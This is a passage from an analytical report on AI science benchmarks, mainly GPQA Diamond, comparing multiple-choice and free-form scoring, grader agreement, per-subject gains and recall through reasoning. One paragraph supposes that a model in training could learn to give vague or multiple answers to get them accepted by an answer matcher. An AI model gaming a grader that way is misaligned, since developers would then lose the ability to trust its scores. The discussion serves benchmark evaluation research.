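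Two of the researchers working with Chandak therefore went through all 198 questions. Each rated every question from 1 to 5 on whether it was specific enough to answer without its options and whether it had only one correct answer. They spent about five minutes on each question, used web searches and calculators, and discussed their disagreements. They kept the 126 questions that both rated at least 4 on both counts. The other 72, more than a third of the test, need the options to make the answer clear.

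Chandak and colleagues then compared the scores of 17 models on the 126 questions with and without options. They graded the free-form answers by answer matching, in which a language model is given the question and the stored answer and checks whether the response has the same meaning as the stored answer. Without the options, scores fell by more than 20 points, and the best model scored 60%.

Blind guessing explains only part of such a fall, since it would raise a score of 60% to just 70%. If the best model's score fell as far as the others', it was over 80% with options, so the options added at least 10 points beyond the effect of guessing.

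All the models wrote more when they had options, which suggests where those points came from. Typically a model worked out an answer as if there were no options, and if its result was not among them, it tried again or went through the options one at a time. An answer that is missing from the list must be wrong, so the list lets a model catch some mistakes without an answer key. This matters for the re-checking hypothesis because some of a model's ability to catch its own mistakes on a multiple-choice test depends on the options. The check fails when a distractor matches the model's mistake, and specialists often write distractors to match likely mistakes.

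The change of format also altered the models' ranking on GPQA Diamond. The open models Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 dropped a long way, while cheap chat models such as GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose.

These results may not hold for the full test, because the 126 questions differ from the other 72 by design and the filter changed the mix of subjects. In MMLU-Pro, a similar filter favoured questions with numerical answers. The two raters were not specialists in every subject, and Chandak and colleagues accept that individual ratings may be wrong. The 17 models included several small and cheap ones, so the 60% figure may also understate what the strongest models of mid-2025 could do.

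### How well each way of grading agrees with a reliable one

A free-form score is worth no more than the grading behind it. Chandak and colleagues measured the agreement between graders with Scott's π, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. It equals m² + (1 − m)², where m is the average share of answers that the two graders mark correct. If one grader marks 50% of the answers correct, the other marks 60% correct, and they agree on 90%, then m is 0.55, Pₑ is 0.505 and π is 0.80.

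Their fullest figures come from MATH, a set of competition problems on which a rule-based program can reliably check free-form answers against the key. They marked Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in several ways and compared the results with the program's.

| Way of marking the model | Grader | π |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer, compared with the key | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Free-form answer, compared with the key | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
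| Free-form answer, judged without the key | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
| Model must call each option true or false separately | Program | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | Program | 0.26 |
| Option the model finds most probable as a continuation of the question | Program | 0.07 |

Multiple-choice results agree poorly with free-form results because the model often picks the right option on problems it can't answer without the options. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but gave a wrong free-form answer. When the model judged each option separately, its average score was close to its free-form score, roughly 50% compared with 52%, but it often got different problems right.

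In the table, DeepSeek-V3's agreement fell from 0.98 with the answer key to 0.72 without it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters and the key did better than one with 671 billion and no key. A grader with the key only has to recognise that two answers mean the same thing, for example after converting units, while one without it has to know the subject.

GPQA Diamond has no rule-based program to compare with, so the two raters marked the free-form answers that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B gave to every question, 792 answers in all. They compared each answer with the key and allowed numerical answers an error of 1%. The ranking of the methods was much the same as on MATH. The two raters agreed with each other most, and the better answer matchers agreed with one rater about as well as the other rater did. Language models judging without the key agreed with the raters less,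 and multiple choice agreed less still. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without the key, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers that they accepted.

### Whether reasoning models exploit the options more

The largest single gain on GPQA Diamond came with reasoning models, so it matters whether they benefit more from answer options than other models do. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models, 11 of them reasoning models, on 15 question sets, including GPQA Diamond, and varied what the models saw.

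| What the model sees | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| Options only | Clues in the options themselves |
| Question only | Ability to produce the answer |
| Question and options together | The usual test score |
| Question first, options after the reasoning | Ability to match a finished answer to an option |
| Any of the formats with options, with "none of the above" in place of one option | Dependence on having the right answer in the list |

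They defined exploitation, the accuracy that a model owes to the options, as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT · (k − 1)/k

where A_MC is accuracy with options and A_FT accuracy without them. E is zero when the options add nothing except lucky guesses. It equals the difference between the chance-corrected score and the free-form score, multiplied by (k − 1)/k. A model that scores 92% with four options and 60% without them has an E of 0.22, or 22 extra correct answers per 100 questions (illustrative numbers).

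Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the gap was larger for reasoning models. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, and OpenAI's o3 scored 77% without them. Working out a slightly wrong answer and then choosing the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

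Reasoning models also did better than ordinary models when they saw only the options. The weakest reasoning model beat the strongest ordinary one, and Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above random guessing. Replacing one option with "none of the above" cut the reasoning models' average lead over ordinary models in this format from 12.6 points to 5.3. The reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time, apparently because they treated the item as a possible trick.

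When the models were given the question, the same change lowered the reasoning models' accuracy by 2 to 15 points. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 recognised 58% of the cases in which the right answer was missing and chose a wrong option in the other 42%.

All of these results are pooled across question sets. For the open models, Raman and colleagues used 5,000 questions from a typical set and 5,800 from a test of economic reasoning. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so it can hardly affect the averages. Several of the sets contain school mathematics or program outputs rather than specialist knowledge, and the comparison covers only questions whose free-form answers a program could mark.

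Their marking rule may also exaggerate the gap. It rounds the stored answer to the precision the model used and then requires an exact match. If the stored answer is 3.3 and the model correctly calculates 3.28, the rule marks it wrong. Given the options, the same model would choose 3.3 and be marked right. Chandak and colleagues' 1% tolerance accepts 3.28, although it would still reject a correct 3.26.

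Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a fair guide to free-form ability when a model reasons before it sees the options. The usual GPQA procedure shows the question and options together. Their study makes it plausible that part of o1's 27-point lead over GPT-4o came from using the options better, but it doesn't show how much.

### Free-form scores of 2026 models

Newer models still score lower when the options are removed. For *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 18 leading models GPQA Diamond questions without options in June 2026. Five language models marked each answer against the key by majority vote. No model marked its own answers, and ties counted as wrong. On the 79 questions that had marked answers from all 18 models, the 11 models that had taken both tests averaged 66% with options and 51% without, and the best score fell from 91% to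 77%.

The table compares each drop in score with the drop that blind guessing would explain. The third column shows the score expected if the model kept the answers it got right without options and guessed at random among four options on every question it missed.

| Scores | Without options | Without options, plus blind guesses | With options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues, best of 17 models, 126 GPQA Diamond questions | 60% | 70% | Over 80%, if it fell as far as the others |
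| Chen, average of 11 models, 79 GPQA Diamond questions | 51% | 63% | 66% |
| Chen, best of 11 models, same questions | 77% | 83% | 91% |

Lucky guessing explains about 12 points of the 15-point drop for Chen's average model, but only about 6 points of the 14-point drop in the best score. The options must have helped in other ways to account for the remaining 8 or so points. That fits Raman and colleagues' claim that stronger models benefit more from the options, although 8 points on 79 questions is only six or seven answers.

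Chen's numbers have errors in both directions. Chen dropped any question on which a model ran out of room or refused to answer. Those were mostly hard, so the remaining 79 questions are easier than the original set, which raises the scores in both formats. But Chen doesn't mention screening out questions that can't be answered properly without their options. If such questions are as common as Chandak and colleagues found, they make up nearly 30 of the 79 and lower the free-form scores for reasons unrelated to ability.

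The same problem affects Chen's main finding about GPQA. Without options, all 18 models missed the same 10 of the 79 questions, while with options there was no question that every model missed. Chen takes this as evidence that open-ended questions make models fail together. Some of the 10 may have had several defensible answers, only one of which was in the answer key. The number also falls to 3 if one favourable vote out of five is enough to pass an answer, and rises to 19 if all the judges must pass it. The judges mostly agreed (a kappa of 0.73 to 0.92, on a scale similar to Scott's π), but no person checked their verdicts.

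Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the best free-form score rose from 60% to 77%, and the drop when the options were removed shrank from over 20 points to about 14. The two studies used different models, questions and markers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the gap has narrowed but not closed. GPT-6 Astra came out after Chen's test, so that test has no free-form score to compare with the model's 96% on multiple choice.

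The gain appears to remain when the options are removed. GPT-4's chance-corrected score of 19% is roughly the highest it could have reached without options, unless the distractors misled it. Going from 19% to 77% is a gain of 58 points, almost the same as the 57-point gain with options. GPT-4 would probably have done somewhat better on Chen's easier questions, which would make the gain smaller. Even so, the options seem to have inflated the scores much more than the gain.

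### Evidence from other tests, and cases where options hurt

The gap varies widely across tests in other fields. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that the average score of twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 82.3% to 50.9% on three sets of medical questions when the options were removed. Luna remained the best without options, but its score also dropped sharply. If every question had four options, blind guessing would explain about 12 of the 31 points lost.

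*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a stricter comparison. Each model answered the same problems both by choosing an option and by writing a program to compute the answer, and the gap was its chance-corrected multiple-choice score minus its computed accuracy. Having to write code changed the stronger models' accuracy by no more than about 3 points, so it does not account for their gaps, though it may for the weakest models.

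On news questions, however, stronger models depended less on the options. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), accuracy across six chatbots was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without. GPT-4o mini lost 22 points, Grok 4 lost 13 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11. This may be because stronger models make fewer mistakes that the options could help correct. Recalling a recent fact also takes less reasoning than solving a problem.

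Answer options can also make no difference to a score, or lower it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that five models scored 9.2 points higher with options on MMLU but 1 point lower on a test of facts about AI, and the 1-point difference was not significant. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of understanding long recordings, 19% of the answers passed only with options and 6% passed only without them. On one question, all five models gave the right answer without options, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer when they saw the options.

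Raman and colleagues acknowledge other studies in which the multiple-choice format lowers scores. In their own experiment, some models worked out the right answer and then chose the wrong letter. When the models had to respond with a single letter and no further reasoning, the rate of this error ranged from under 1% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 67.5% for Qwen2.5-32B.

Specialists wrote GPQA's distractors, so they may mislead a model more often than the machine-written ones in other tests. In Chen's results, both the average model's score and the best score on GPQA Diamond were still higher with options than without them. The figures from medicine, news and audio don't show how large that gain is for science.

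### Whether the test needs its options to be gradable

About two-thirds of GPQA Diamond can still be marked automatically when the answer options are removed. Chandak and colleagues' results show that, on the 126 questions with a single clear answer, a language model given the answer key can mark free-form answers almost as reliably as a person can. On the other 72, the options define what counts as correct, so sceptics of the checkability thesis are right that these questions are checkable only because of their format.

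Removing the answer key harms grading more than removing the options does, because judges without the key accept too many wrong answers. Reliable grading with a key therefore depends mainly on the specialists who supplied the answers, and less on the options. This extends the answer-key hypothesis to questions that nobody has turned into multiple choice, which developers could also use as long as someone has stored a short, unique answer.

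Cost is not much of an obstacle to removing the options. Chandak and colleagues found that marking their 17 models by answer matching cost no more than a multiple-choice test, because the models wrote shorter answers without options and the matcher added little. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes an even cheaper method for the same 126 questions, in which a program looks for an exact match and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, then serves as the judge.

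Marking multiple-choice answers can also introduce errors. Chen first used a program that took the first letter in a response as the answer, but had to mark everything again because this method wrongly scored models that wrote long answers. The correction changed Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by 26 points and the average model's by 5.

Answer matching became dependable only recently. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, agreed with human graders about as poorly as multiple choice does. Developers who wanted to grade science questions automatically therefore had a much better reason to use multiple choice in 2023 than in 2025.

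Matching an answer against a key does not suit every task, and is sometimes harder than checking the answer directly. To check that a network contains a loop, a program can look for one. To check that it is the same network as a stored example, the program has to determine whether any relabelling makes the two identical, and no known method is always fast. Tasks with many correct answers, such as writing a proof or a program, need a different kind of checker.

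A matcher would also be more likely to be exploited in training than in testing, since the model could learn to give vague answers, or several at once, to get one accepted. Chandak and colleagues did not test their matchers against such behaviour. They suggest also publishing multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher. Checking answers against a stored letter is much harder to exploit in this way, which remains a good reason to keep the options.

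## Which subjects and which kinds of question improved

Overall scores do not show which questions the newer models learned to answer. If the re-checking hypothesis is right, scores should improve more on questions a model can work through step by step than on questions it has to answer from memory. Physics questions tend to be of the first kind and biology questions lean more towards the second, so scores by subject are a rough test of the hypothesis. GPQA Diamond has 86 physics, 93 chemistry and 19 biology questions, according to *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study of nine models.

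### From GPT-4o to o1

The subject scores in the table come from an appendix to OpenAI's announcement of o1 and are for a single attempt at each question. The last column is each subject's gain multiplied by its share of the 198 questions. For physics, that is 33.3 × 86/198, or 14.5 points.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain | Share of errors removed | Points added to the overall score |
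|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 | 82% | 14.5 |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 | 41% | 11.5 |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 | 20% | 0.7 |
| All | 198 | 50.6% | 77.3% | 26.7 | 54% | 26.7 |

Physics accounted for a little over half of the rise and chemistry for most of the rest. Biology makes up less than a tenth of the test, so even a perfect biology score would have added only 3.7 points to the total.

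The 19 biology questions are too few to show that reasoning training does little for biology. Each question counts for more than 5 points, and the standard error of each biology score is about 11 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% range for the gain runs from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 38, which includes the gain in physics. With majority voting over 64 attempts, which removes most of the models' own randomness, GPT-4o got 12 of the 19 questions right and o1 got 13.

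The comparison between physics and chemistry rests on more questions, but physics gained only 8.8 points more than chemistry, slightly less than the standard error of that difference. Physics has a clear lead only in the share of remaining errors removed. GPT-4o already answered a larger share of physics questions correctly, and o1 removed four-fifths of the errors that were left in physics, compared with two-fifths in chemistry. The two subjects ended 28 points apart, about five times the standard error of that gap.

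### Subject scores since 2024

Other reasoning models of early 2025 had the same weakness. Balachandran and colleagues ran GPQA Diamond five times on each of nine models, five of them reasoning models (o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking). All five did more than 25% better in physics than in chemistry or biology. They also wrote more on the chemistry questions than on the others, without getting more of them right. The researchers took the extra length as a sign that the models were struggling, but they note that the questions have no difficulty ratings, so the chemistry questions may simply be harder.

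R1's result is some evidence against the rewards hypothesis. DeepSeek trained R1 on about three times as many chemistry questions as physics questions, yet it did worse in chemistry. This isn't decisive, because R1 may have started much further behind in chemistry, and DeepSeek published no subject scores from before the training.

The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model trained to imitate worked solutions. A version called Phi-4-reasoning-plus was then trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, for only 90 steps and with about 6,000 problems. The report finds smaller improvements in biology and chemistry than in mathematics and physics. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the 2025 AIME from 63.1% to 78.0%, but the GPQA Diamond score only from 67.1% to 69.3%. The GPQA gain is about four questions, and the scores of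 individual runs varied by more than 2 points.

Public leaderboards don't break down 2026 models' scores by subject, but the overall scores are now high enough to limit how low any subject's score can be. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which leads the Vals AI leaderboard with 95.45%, missed nine questions. Even if all nine were in chemistry, it answered 84 of the 93 chemistry questions correctly, or 90%. Its chemistry score can therefore be at most 10 points below its physics score, whereas o1's was 28 points below.

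By the same arithmetic, most of the gain since o1 must have come from chemistry. The overall score rose 18 points between o1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. o1 missed so few physics questions that physics could have added at most 3 of those points, and biology could also have added at most 3, so chemistry must have added at least 12. Chemistry also accounts for more than half of the total rise since GPT-4o, and physics for less than 40%. The scores come from different evaluators, but a difference of a few points in o1's score would not change this much.

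It is harder to tell whether biology scores improved. If all nine of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's misses were in biology, it got only 10 of the 19 biology questions right, compared with o1's 13. But for it to have done no better than o1, at least six of its nine misses would have to be in biology, which has only a tenth of the questions. That is unlikely unless an unusual number of the biology answers in the key are wrong.

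Physics scores rose first, and chemistry scores followed within about 18 months. The re-checking hypothesis can explain this order but not why chemistry caught up. Developers may have collected more chemistry questions with answer keys, or larger models may know more chemistry. Test questions may also have leaked, which would help most in the subject where models were still getting the most questions wrong.

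Chemistry scores are also far from perfect on newer tests. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) scored 28 models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Leading models reached about 62% in organic chemistry and 49% in polymer chemistry and physics. In biochemistry, safety filters stopped two Claude models from answering some questions about viruses and the structure of pathogens. The graders counted every refusal as a wrong answer, so the models could lose marks for reasons unrelated to their knowledge. Refusals may distort GPQA results in the same way.

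*ScienceArena* (2026) tested models on recent international science olympiads for secondary-school students, and they scored highest in biology. The paper cautions that the biology olympiad has fixed answers and that many of its questions reward careful elimination among a few options, while chemistry answers must be marked against a list of steps. These results suggest that biology is not inherently a weak subject for language models, although a school olympiad and a doctoral-level test may test different kinds of biology.

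### Derivation and recall

Balachandran and colleagues suggest that physics took an early lead because many of its problems can be split into simpler mathematical steps, whereas the chemistry and biology problems depend more on knowledge or on field-specific steps, such as breaking down a reaction. A model trained on mathematics would therefore gain most on the physics problems. It could also catch errors in a derivation by checking the units or repeating the calculation another way.

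OpenAI's voting results fit this account. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by 9.1 points in physics, 2.8 in chemistry and 1.6 in biology. Voting does little when a model repeats the same mistake, but it helps when the errors vary from one attempt to the next, because the wrong answers split the vote and the right one can win. GPT-4o's physics errors seem to have included many careless slips of the kind that a longer, more careful chain of thought would remove. Its chemistry errors were more consistent, as they would be if it lacked a fact or misunderstood a reaction.

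Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) test this more directly in *Theoria*. Their system has one language model answer a question, then rewrites the reasoning as a chain of small steps, each with a stated justification. Other language models that can search the web but can't see the answer key judge every step, and the system certifies the answer only if the whole chain passes. On 65 GPQA Diamond questions, it certified all 7 answers in general physics and 5 of 7 in particle physics, but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry. The physics answers were therefore much easier to check without a key, as the re-checking hypothesis assumes.

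But the model often answered correctly without checkable reasoning. It got 59 of the 65 questions right. Of the 34 answers that the system certified, 33 were correct, compared with 26 of the 31 it declined to certify. With only six wrong answers, that difference in accuracy could be due to chance. By 2026, a strong model could answer most organic chemistry questions correctly without producing an argument that another model would accept line by line.

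Re-checking also fails on some physics problems. In the olympiad results, a typical physics error was a wrong approximation or a badly defined variable near the start that carried through the later parts of the answer. Repeating the arithmetic will not reveal such a mistake, because the arithmetic is correct.

Dividing questions into calculation and recall is harder than dividing them by subject. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) has a language model score each question from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (strictly multi-step reasoning). A question starts at 0 and gains 0.5 if it contains numerical values, 0.3 for each calculation step and 0.2 for a unit conversion. It loses 0.4 if the answer appears word for word in science textbooks. The sample question about two quantum states would score at least 0.8, since it contains numbers and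 needs a calculation.

This scheme can misclassify organic chemistry questions. A question that asks for the product of five successive reactions may contain no numbers or calculations, so it would earn no points and count as recall, even though the solver has to work out what each reaction does to the molecule and use the result in the next step. The scheme defines reasoning to include deductions but gives points only for arithmetic.

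The olympiad results suggest that this third kind of work, keeping track of a molecule's structure, is the hardest part of chemistry for models. Models scored 64.5% on chemistry questions that required structural diagrams and 74.1% on the others. The gap was wider for images: models scored 63.3% on chemistry questions that relied on them and 83.1% on those that did not. A lack of chemical vocabulary rarely caused the errors. GPQA has no images, but its chemistry questions often describe structures in words, and a solver must reconstruct them.

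A better test of the re-checking hypothesis than subject scores would be to sort the 198 questions into calculation, deduction without numbers and recall, and compare old and new models on each group. The groups would be small, however. In a group of 60 questions, a score near 50% would have a standard error of 6.5 points, which is small enough to detect a gain like the one in physics but too large to separate two similar gains.

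### Whether thinking helps a model remember

If a chain of thought could not improve recall, the re-checking hypothesis would predict a lasting gap between questions whose answers must be derived and questions whose answers must be remembered. In 2024, the evidence favoured this view. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared 14 language models with and without a written chain of thought on 20 sets of questions, and reviewed earlier studies. The gains were large in mathematics and logic and small elsewhere. On MMLU, writing out the reasoning made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. But the study tested ordinary models prompted to reason and appeared in the same month as o1, so it is weak evidence about models trained with reinforcement learning to use a chain of thought.

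Later studies of reasoning models have found that reasoning does help them recall facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so they could compare the two modes while holding each model's stored knowledge constant. They used two sets of factual questions, 2,000 in total, most of which required a single fact and no deduction, and gave each model up to 100 attempts per question. Reasoning raised the chance that at least one attempt would be right for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. It did not help more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones.

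Gekhman and colleagues found two mechanisms by which reasoning improves accuracy. The first is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Longer filler stopped helping beyond a point, and on the first set accuracy declined when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens. The second mechanism is what they call factual priming, in which the model writes down related facts that make the answer easier to retrieve. When the researchers extracted those facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with its reasoning switched off, most of the gain came back. However, an invented fact in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

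*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail to recall facts they have stored. The study used ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected more than 4 million answers from 13 models. A fact counted as stored if the model could complete it in a passage close to the original, and as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them asking for the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that a model could not recall directly. Together these ranges imply a gain of roughly 10 to 21 facts per hundred.

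That is close to the gain reasoning models made on some subjects, so a higher score in a recall-heavy subject need not mean that the models had learned new science. But Calderon and colleagues tested facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training. A model may never have stored a doctoral-level fact that appears in only three papers, in which case more thinking won't recover it.

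*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* reports that turning reasoning on can help, but lengthening it further usually doesn't. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy on three tests of factual knowledge. With longer reasoning, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points on one of these tests. The extra errors came mostly from questions that the models had previously declined to answer. In one example, a small OpenAI model first suggested that an event was "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly confident in the wrong date.

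The paper also gives a theoretical reason. A model's parameters are fixed after training, and further computation cannot add information about an arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, that they do not contain. This agrees with the other two studies, in which thinking helped the model recall facts it had already stored. It also suggests that thinking stops helping once the model has found the stored facts it can reach.

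On GPQA Diamond, thinking should look somewhat better than it does in that study. The test gives no credit for declining to answer and no penalty for a wrong letter, so a model loses nothing by becoming more willing to answer. The printed options also help with recall, since a model may recognise an answer that it could not produce unaided. In Calderon and colleagues' results, models had trouble producing answers to reversed questions but no trouble recognising the right answer in a list.

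Reinforcement learning can also train recall directly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they can by default. Adding an instruction to think step by step raised one model's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions, but it did not help on mathematics, where the models evidently did not need it. Training with automatic rewards on factual questions then made models better at retrieving what they had memorized. This supports the answer-key hypothesis over a strict version of the re-checking hypothesis, because rewards from an answer key improved performance even though a model cannot derive a remembered fact.

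### Whether GPQA measures reasoning or retrieval

These results bear on a dispute over whether GPQA tests reasoning, as companies often claim. The blog From the New World argues that it instead measures highly specific expertise by design, because its makers kept questions that clever people from other fields could not answer. On this view, a high score shows that a model retrieves specialised information better than a search engine does, but not that it reasons better than people.

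The objection is right that specialist knowledge is necessary, but that does not make it sufficient. The non-experts could search the web, so they could have looked up many of the answers if the questions had asked only for facts. They failed at least partly because they did not know which facts mattered or how to combine them. One question, which asks for a number of isomers and has the answer 16, needs both chemistry and patient enumeration. A reader with a doctorate in organic chemistry commented below the blog post that he suspected most chemists with his training would have to write out every possibility to get it right.

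Score gains between models that share the same knowledge are better evidence of what GPQA tests than the design of the test is. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 share a base model, so most of R1-Zero's lead probably came from better use of what the model already knew. A chain of thought improves both deduction and recall, so it is uncertain how much each contributed. The higher scores after reasoning training therefore do not prove that GPQA tests reasoning.

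Balachandran and colleagues reported another result that seems to favour the retrieval side. They gave each model five attempts at a question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. By that measure, GPT-4o came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average for a single attempt. They concluded that an ordinary model is already very likely to produce reasoning as accurate as a reasoning model's, and only needs a way to pick it out. The four-option format weakens that conclusion considerably, because five random guesses would include the right answer on 76% of the questions, which is about the reasoning models' score.

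### How much expert judgement the filter leaves in

Practising scientists also have to judge which of two conflicting measurements to believe, whether an approximation is safe, and which unexplained result deserves a year's work. Competent people often disagree about such things, and GPQA Diamond's selection rule removed most of the questions they disagreed on.

Balachandran and colleagues put expert accuracy on the Diamond set at 81.3%. If that is the score of the two specialists who vetted each question, the selection rule shows how often they were unanimous. Every Diamond question had either two correct experts or one, so with a share x of the first kind the average score is

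x + (1 − x)/2 = 0.813

which gives x = 0.63. On about 124 questions both experts were right, and on about 74 one of them was wrong but later described the mistake. More than a third of the test therefore consists of questions that a specialist can get wrong on a first attempt. But the specialist could recognise the error once they had seen the answer, which would rarely happen in a real dispute over what the evidence means.

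Reaching the answer still takes some judgement. A physicist must decide which terms to ignore, and a chemist must decide which of several possible reactions will dominate. The test leaves out judgement about questions with no agreed answer, including whether a question is well posed. Its writers decided whether each question was well posed before any model received it, and the four options narrow the choice further.

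Vetting by experts doesn't remove every disputed answer either. Saldivar and Slivinski also tested their system on 185 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection that specialists wrote and checked. The system certified nine answers that contradicted the answer key. A panel of four language models reviewed these and supported the system's answer on two and the key's on one, but reached no consensus on the other six. Specialists might have settled more of them, but some of the disputes seemed to depend on how to interpret the question.

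Asking models to predict research results can help show whether exam skill brings judgement with it. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested six models in several formats. On multiple-choice questions, they averaged 64% in biology and 62% in physics. Each yes-or-no question whose answer was yes was paired with an altered version whose answer was no, so guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 51% in biology and 47% in physics on these questions. When they wrote predictions in their own words, their biology answers averaged 4 out of 10, and the paper reports consistently weaker answers in chemistry and physics.

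## Progress on science tasks that have no answer key

The checkability thesis predicts that AI improves more slowly on science tasks that a program cannot grade. GPQA Diamond cannot test that prediction because all its questions have an answer key. The evidence has to come from tasks that require similar expertise but are harder to grade, ranging from short-answer questions that still have a key to research that only another scientist can judge.

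### Short answers and work that a program can check

Humanity's Last Exam is the closest of these to GPQA. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in January 2025, with about 2,500 questions written by specialists in more than a hundred subjects. About three-quarters of the questions ask for a short typed answer, and the rest are multiple choice. No model reached 10% at release. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose by at least 55 points in 20 months, while GPQA Diamond scores took almost three years to rise by 57. Part of the gain comes from tools such as web search, which the 2026 models could use and the first ones could not.

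The rise has since slowed. AI Stats, an unofficial tracker, lists 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the best score barely changed in the next five months. Differences this small mean little, because the same model's score can vary between reports. Claude Opus 5 has 63.6% in OpenAI's table and 64.7% in *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a model built for long tasks.

Wrong answers in the key may be holding scores down. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for biology, published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. The paper found that published evidence contradicted the key on 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Saldivar and Slivinski's checking system also contradicted nine of the exam's answers, and most of those disputes remained unsettled. If 29% of all the exam's answers were wrong,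 which nobody has shown, a perfect solver would score about 71%, and today's best models would be close to that limit.

The makers kept questions that leading models had failed, which helps to explain the errors, because a question with a wrong key passes that filter easily. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key and that the models can answer 75% of the rest. The filter keeps all 5 faulty questions and about 24 sound ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 17%. The filter pushes the first scores towards zero, which makes the later rise look steeper. The exam also has no standard human score.

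A program can also check longer work if the work produces a testable result. In Terminal-Bench Science, the science version of Terminal-Bench, a model works at a computer's command line and test scripts check the outcome. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 22.4% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scores 64.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 21.4% and Fable 5.1 scores 52.6%.

Between the same two OpenAI models, the score on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, rose only from 60.5% to 63.4%. A language model grades each answer on this test against a list of criteria written by experts, a method called rubric grading. Scores on two life-science tests in the table also rose little, from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench and from 32.3% to 37.1% on GeneBench Pro.

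The gain was 42 points on the test graded by a program and 3 points on the test graded with a rubric. This fits the thesis, but the two tests differ in much more than grading. GPT-6 Astra's main advance was in operating software, which helps on a test of computer work but hardly at all on medical questions. OpenAI also chose which tests to put in the table.

### One field, two kinds of grading

A fairer comparison would keep the field the same and vary the grading. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that comes close to this, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Its two tracks both cover physics, chemistry and biology.

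The Olympiad track has 100 questions written by former medallists and national coaches from the international science olympiads. Each answer is a number, a formula or a short phrase. One biology question describes an experiment in which two drugs change how cells process a gene's RNA, and asks what mainly drives the change. The stored answer is "RNA polymerase elongation rate". GPT-5 compares the tested model's answer with the stored one. Chandak and colleagues found this method, called answer matching, reliable on GPQA.

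The Research track has 60 questions written by working scientists. Each is a piece of a research project and would take a researcher at least three to five hours. One chemistry question asks how replacing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-based dye changes its electronic structure, spectrum and reactivity, and how chemists make the replacement. The question's writer supplies a ten-point rubric. An answer earns one point for explaining why conventional synthesis gives chemists little control over those positions, or half a point for mentioning the limitation without explaining it. GPT-5 adds up the points, and an answer passes with seven or more.

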